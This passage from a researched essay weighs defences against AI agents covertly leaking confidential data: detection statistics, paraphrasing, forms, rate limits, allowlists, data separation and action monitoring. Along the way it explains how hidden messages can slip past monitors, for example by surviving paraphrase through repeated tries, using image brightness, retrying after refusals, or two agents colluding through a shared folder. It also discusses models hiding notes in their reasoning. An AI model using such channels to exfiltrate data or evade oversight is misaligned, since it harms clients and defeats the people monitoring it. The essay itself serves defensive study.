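For half its alarms to be real, a detector that catches 9 leaks a day could raise only 9 false alarms a day, or one for every 111,000 harmless messages. It would be hard to check whether a product was that accurate. *STEGOGUARD-LM* tested 104 clean answers and had one false alarm, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. When a test produces no false alarms in *n* clean messages, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 100,000, a vendor would therefore need to test about 300,000 messages known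 to be clean and get no false alarms.

### Combining signals

Two imperfect detectors can do far better together if they make different mistakes. Suppose a second detector also has a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are unrelated to the first detector's. If the company investigates only messages that both flag, it will catch 8.1 of the 10 leaks and have about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 13 will be real. Investigating messages that either detector flags would catch 9.9 leaks but produce nearly 20,000 false alarms.

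Each independent flag multiplies the odds that a message leaks. Those odds are about 1 to 100,000 before anyone checks the message. A flag from a detector that is 90 times as likely to flag a leak as a harmless message raises them to about 1 to 1,100. A second, independent flag of the same strength raises them to about 1 to 12.

Auto mode's two steps show that much of this gain is possible in practice. The second step removed about 95% of the false alarms from the quick first step and dismissed only about 4% of the artificial data thefts that the first step had caught. Both steps used the same model and the same information, but the second allowed more time for reasoning.

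Adding more measurements of the same text may improve detection only slightly. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, measurements of how probable the wording looked had an AUROC of 0.891 alone. Adding all the other measurements except the scanner for invisible characters raised it to 0.897.

Signals from different sources are more likely to fail separately. At the consulting firm, a DLP rule might find a figure that matches another client's fee, a log might show that the agent had opened that client's folder, and an address check might show that the report was going to someone else. Each signal has innocent explanations, but the three seldom occur together by chance. However, if the firm is working on a joint project for both clients, all three could appear on proper reports.

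A company can also pool evidence from several messages, as the partner could with her reports, but an agent can send a short secret in only a few. A six-digit fee could fit in as few as five answers that hide four bits each. If the detector's scores followed bell curves and each answer added independent evidence, judging the five answers together would raise the detection rate from about 7% to 33%, with false alarms held at 1%. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the strict detector in *STEGOGUARD-LM* caught only about 1% of single answers.

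An agent can handle some alarms without a person. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually takes a moment of the agent's time instead of a reviewer's. This suits a careless agent, but an agent working for an attacker can use the refusals to try again.

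## Can outbound content be made safe without detecting the leak?

A firm can guard against hidden messages without detecting them or suspecting a particular report. Its software can change the parts of a report that could hold a message, which will garble any message there. The firm can also limit how much its agent sends, where the agent can send it, and which files the agent can read.

### What wartime censors did to the mail

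Censors in the Second World War could alter what someone sent without any evidence that the sender was a spy. They crossed out anything that could easily hold a code, such as a long string of digits, and sometimes deleted harmless-looking sentences at random. In the US post office, as Anderson recounts, they also removed the X's from love letters, moved the hands of watches in the mail, and replaced loose stamps and blank paper.

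The telegram in which "dead" became "deceased" may come from an earlier war than Anderson thought. Futility Closet (2016), a blog, quotes an account in which the telegram passed through British censorship on its way from Sweden to New York during the First World War. In that account, the censor had only a hunch that something was wrong with the word. The reply suggested he was right, because someone who had received ordinary bad news would be unlikely to ask which word was correct.

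Anderson gives two conditions under which a censor can block a hidden message completely. The censor must understand normal messages at least as well as the people sending them, and the part that could hold a secret must be fully separable from the part the recipient needs. The hands of a watch meet the second condition, because a censor can move them and the buyer will reset the watch anyway. In many other cases, a censor can only reduce how much hidden information gets through, because changing everything that might hold a secret would spoil the message.

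### Standardising characters, layout and pictures

Data that a file contains but does not display is usually easy to separate from the text. Software can copy the visible words of a report into a new file with a standard set of characters and a standard layout, leaving behind old drafts and invisible characters. This has few drawbacks, apart from the trouble with languages such as Persian and the loss of any hidden material the client wanted, such as a record of edits. It does not change what the report openly states or implies, its choice of words, or when the firm sends it.

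*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes software that standardises an agent's messages and applies several of the other measures below. Metere tested it with 15 programs that hid data in text, images, sound or the timing of messages, each paired with a program that tried to recover the data. Metere works for Enclawed, a company that builds such software, and chose which hiding methods to test, so the results show how well the software handles methods its designer anticipated.

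By default, the monitor makes only changes that a reader wouldn't notice, blocks recognisable passwords and logs anything else suspicious. In this mode it removed all the hidden data from five of the nine text channels for which Metere lists results. It removed none from the other four, which included spacing and synonym choice, but it logged every attempt. With all its measures switched on, the monitor removed all the hidden data from all nine channels. Metere warns that this stricter mode can also alter or block legitimate messages, such as a long piece of code or a carefully formatted table.

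Metere measures what gets through by mutual information. If *X* is a hidden bit and *Y* is the bit that the receiving program reads, then:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ (*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)))

For a random bit, this score is 1 if the receiver always recovers the bit and 0 if the receiver's answer is unrelated to it. A score of 0 shows only that one particular program recovered nothing. A better one might recover something from the same text, so the scores are minimum estimates of what got through.

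Pictures are harder to standardise because viewers need more of what is in them. Metere's software rounds the colour values in an image, changing each by at most 2 steps out of 255. This removed messages hidden in the finest details, but a sender who made slightly larger changes could still get one through. The sender could also use a property that matters to the viewer, such as overall brightness. Making every chart equally bright would ruin some of them, so the software allows eight levels. A sender could therefore hide up to 3 bits in each picture's brightness, enough to send a six-digit fee in seven pictures.

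### Rewriting the words

Changing a text may easily destroy a message hidden in its wording, even if the message is impossible to detect. Many of the methods with proofs of security need the receiver to have exactly the text that the sender produced, so changing a few words can garble the message.

The simplest way to rewrite a text is by rule. A program might always use the same word from a group of synonyms, write contractions in full and prefer the active voice. In a separate test of four channels that hide data in such choices, with 40 trials each, Metere's receivers recovered nearly everything without the rules and did no better than chance with them. But the rules cover only the choices their author listed, and Metere acknowledges that no finite set of rules can cover clause order or a writer's individual phrasing. The monitor has an optional language model that rephrases the whole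 message to deal with these, but Metere's measurements did not include it.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden data survives when a language model rewrites the text. They were concerned that a model might hide notes to itself in the wording of its written reasoning. They used programs to hide random messages in answers to 256 general requests and 254 maths problems, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers, and checked whether a matching program could still read the messages. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden data to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

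These averages can hide cases where the whole message gets through. Some of the methods hid 30 bits at a time. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, a 30-bit message that survives intact in 8% of answers and disappears from the rest counts as 2 bits per answer. A six-digit fee needs only about 20 bits. If an agent hid the fee in 20 answers, each with an independent 8% chance of success, the fee would get through at least once about 81% of the time.

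Paraphrasing left the maths answers almost as good but lowered quality scores on the general requests by 8%. At the prices and speeds of October 2023, using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4 added about 5% to the cost and 50% to the waiting time. Some content was also hard to paraphrase. A weaker model might recognise that an unusual example could hold a message but be unable to think of another, and in program code it might not know which steps it could safely reorder. At the consulting firm, a paraphraser could reword a case study without knowing why the agent had picked that one.

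The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte comes from models that are long out of date, and current models may be better at both hiding messages and rewriting them. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a rewriter too weak to understand a hidden message and preserve it, but good enough not to spoil the text. They warned that this would become harder if the gap between the strongest models and the trusted ones grew. In a later experiment by Gisler and colleagues, a model with a preference for dolphins passed it on by paraphrasing unrelated sentences. A rewriter can therefore add its own signal, so the firm would need to trust it more than it trusts the agent.

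Even a perfect rewriter keeps openly stated facts, because its job is to preserve the meaning. If page 31 gives the other client's fee, the paraphrase will too. Roger and Greenblatt also tried telling the paraphraser to keep only what was relevant to the original question. That might remove the fee, but it has the same problem as Goel and Gurevych's reviewer, which deleted much that the recipient needed.

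### Forms instead of prose

During the First World War, British soldiers could avoid the delays of censorship by sending the printed Field Service Postcard. It listed statements such as "I am quite well", and the soldier crossed out those that didn't apply. According to The Postal Museum, he could add his signature and the date, but the army would destroy a card with anything else written on it.

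The card had about a dozen phrases, so it could have carried about 12 bits if a soldier had been free to cross out any of them, although many of the combinations would have made no sense. The poet Wilfred Owen used another signal. According to the University of Texas at Austin (2012), he had agreed with his mother that crossing out "I am being sent down to base" twice meant he was advancing to the front. On another card, shown in the University of Oxford's *Field postcard*, the sender faintly wrote a Christmas greeting in the margin.

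A firm can prevent both tricks by having software read the agent's choices and enter them in a clean copy of the form. The agent then has no control over the file, so it can't include undisplayed data. It also writes no free text, so it can't hide a message in the wording, or state or hint at another client's fee in a sentence.

An agent that fills in a form can still hide data in its choice of answers. Ten questions with four possible answers each can carry 20 bits, enough for a six-digit fee. Lampson's solution was to let the customer determine what went into the program's bill, and the firm could likewise have its accounting software fill in the figures. But clients pay a consulting firm for explanations, which are hard to reduce to form fields. Forms are more practical for routine messages such as refunds, bookings and delivery updates.

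### Why the size of the secret matters

All these measures leave room for a few bits, and whether that matters depends on the size of what the firm is protecting. A 256-bit encryption key takes up 32 bytes, the same as 32 characters of plain English text. A customer database might take up a gigabyte. The weights of a large AI model, which are the numbers it learns in training, can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

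The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for computers that handle classified data, includes *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which addresses how much leakage to tolerate. It classes a covert channel's bandwidth as high if the channel can carry more than 100 bits per second, about the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The reasoning was that a computer is hardly secure if it can leak data as fast as people normally read data from it.

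The guideline accepts channels slower than one bit per second in most settings. Many of these came from the basic design of the machine, and closing them would have slowed it down. For channels that might exceed one bit every 10 seconds, the guideline recommends that the system be able to record their use wherever possible, so that administrators could notice a serious leak and respond.

The next table shows how long it would take to leak different secrets at these three speeds, assuming a 1-gigabyte database and a model with 100 billion weights of 2 bytes each.

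| Secret | 100 bits per second | 1 bit per second | 1 bit in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit fee | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 256-bit key | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Customer database | 2.5 years | 250 years | 2,500 years |
| Model weights | 500 years | 50,000 years | 500,000 years |

A channel slow enough to be acceptable in 1985 would therefore take centuries to leak the database but only about four minutes to leak the key. The Orange Book dealt with programs that shared a computer and could signal to each other continuously, so its thresholds don't transfer directly to an agent that sends a few emails a day. But the same difference appears when the data is hidden in text. At Roger and Greenblatt's 3 bits per kilobyte, leaking the database would take about 2.7 terabytes of paraphrased reports. Leaking the key would take about 85 kilobytes, less than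 a 40-page report with 3,000 characters a page.

A limit on volume also slows the leak of data that isn't hidden. If an agent can send only 1 megabyte a day, copying out the uncompressed database takes 1,000 days, and copying the weights takes nearly 550 years. But the key or the fee is small enough to go in the first message. The limit causes little trouble for an agent that mostly writes text, but it gets in the way if the agent has to send videos or large data files.

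Metere's monitor is more selective and limits only suspicious data. Each destination has an allowance that refills at a fixed rate, and once it is used up, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. The monitor estimates how much hidden data a message might carry, partly by looking for text that resembles random characters. It deliberately overestimates, so a harmless attachment can use up some of the allowance, but a secret hidden in natural prose would probably use little of it.

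The firm can restrict timing in a similar way, by sending messages on a fixed schedule. In Metere's tests, rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing messages at a constant rate closed it. Standard message lengths would likewise keep the agent from encoding data in message size. A fixed schedule delays messages, which may not matter for a quarterly report but would be irritating in a conversation. Even with these restrictions, Metere points out, an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send anything.

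### Approved destinations

If the agent can contact only addresses on a list, it can't send data directly to a stranger, whether the data is in plain sight or hidden in the wording. A list would also have stopped the agents from using guessed email addresses in the Singapore and Korean tests. But it can't stop data from going to the wrong person on the list. The client who receives the quarterly report is an approved recipient, but must not learn what another client pays.

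Approving an entire website can be too broad. The coding agents in *PixelLeak* published screenshots on GitHub, which their companies used every day for legitimate work. An upload that is routine in a private project may be a leak in a public one, so Anthropic has auto mode check the destination. The judge also has separate rules for secrets and for confidential information, covering who may access each and where it may go.

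Some evidence suggests that this information helps. Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo's attacks mainly by giving the judge more information about its surroundings, including which code projects were public and how it should handle data. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic made several changes at once, so the test doesn't show how much the destination check contributed. The company says some risk remains because auto mode still relies on a model's judgement.

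### Keeping the data away from the sender

The firm could also keep private data away from any agent that can send messages. This removes one of Willison's three conditions, and it works against all five kinds of leak. If the agent writing one client's report can open only that client's folder, it cannot state, hint at or encode another client's fee, or signal it through the timing of its emails.

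Unlike rewriting or rate limits, restricting the agent to one client's files protects a six-digit fee as well as a large database. But it depends on how well the firm has sorted its files. A memo containing a password, or notes on a colleague's sick leave, might be in that client's folder by mistake. The agent can still leak whatever it needs for its task, so a planted instruction could make it send the client's own figures to someone else.

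Separation also prevents some useful work. An agent that can read only one folder can't tell the partner which of her clients pays too little, or reuse a solution that worked for another client. She could give a second agent access to every folder but no outside connection, and read its answers herself. If she then pastes part of an answer into a report, someone has to check that text because it is now outbound content.

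### Judging actions instead of words

When the firm can't separate the data in advance, it can monitor how the agent uses that data. Li and colleagues built a monitoring system for research supercomputers in which the limits on each agent's actions can come from the user, a template or a language model that infers them from the task.

The system also compares agents with each other. In one of the four test attacks, one agent left data in a shared folder and a second agent sent it out. Each agent looked harmless on its own. A program that analysed one agent at a time missed all four attacks. Simulated DLP software, a file monitor and a strict sandbox (a closed environment for running programs) each caught two.

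Small secrets could still get out, because the system normally checks each agent once a second and responds only after a breach. In tests on a real machine, it took about half a second to detect an attack, by which time 50 to 519 bytes had typically left. Even 50 bytes is more than enough for a 32-byte key. These amounts depend on how fast the test attacks sent data. On a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, an attacker could send more than 60 megabytes in half a second, so this kind of monitoring works better with a limit on how fast agents can send data.

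Li and colleagues had no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. They warn that the system works only as well as its rules. If the rules allow the agent to open every client's folder, opening the wrong one isn't a violation. Yang and colleagues found the same problem with judges that weren't told what the user had authorised. Listing what an agent may do is still easier than listing every sentence it must not write, because a task involves a limited number of files and recipients.

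Metere's monitor applies a similar idea to pictures and sound. It sends an image unaltered if a trusted program, such as one that draws charts, has signed it with a digital key, and otherwise degrades it. This avoids having to decide whether a picture looks suspicious. But an attacker who takes over the charting program can use it to sign anything until someone restarts it.

### Agents that need the outside world

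People use agents to act in the outside world, and every restriction reduces what the agents can do. Metere observes that a useful agent must be allowed to communicate, and Li and colleagues note that scientific work already requires broad access to files, tools and outside services. An agent that looks for suppliers can't work from a list of approved websites, because its job is to find companies that nobody has listed yet.

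People also loosen restrictions that slow them down. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode now ignores the broadest ones. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the people who chose it may already have been more productive.

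The objection is strongest against permanent limits on a general-purpose agent, which may need broad access over a year but much less for any one task. The partner could use one agent to search the open web without access to client files, and another to write a report from one client's folder and send it only to her. But she would have to set up permissions for each task and move material between the agents. That takes time, so she may be tempted to give one agent access to everything.

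Some tasks need both private data and access to the open web. To find a cheaper supplier for a client, the agent needs information on what the client buys and roughly what it pays, and the agent's searches may reveal some of this to the websites it visits. The firm can withhold the client's name and give a price range instead of the exact figure, but withholding information makes the search less useful.
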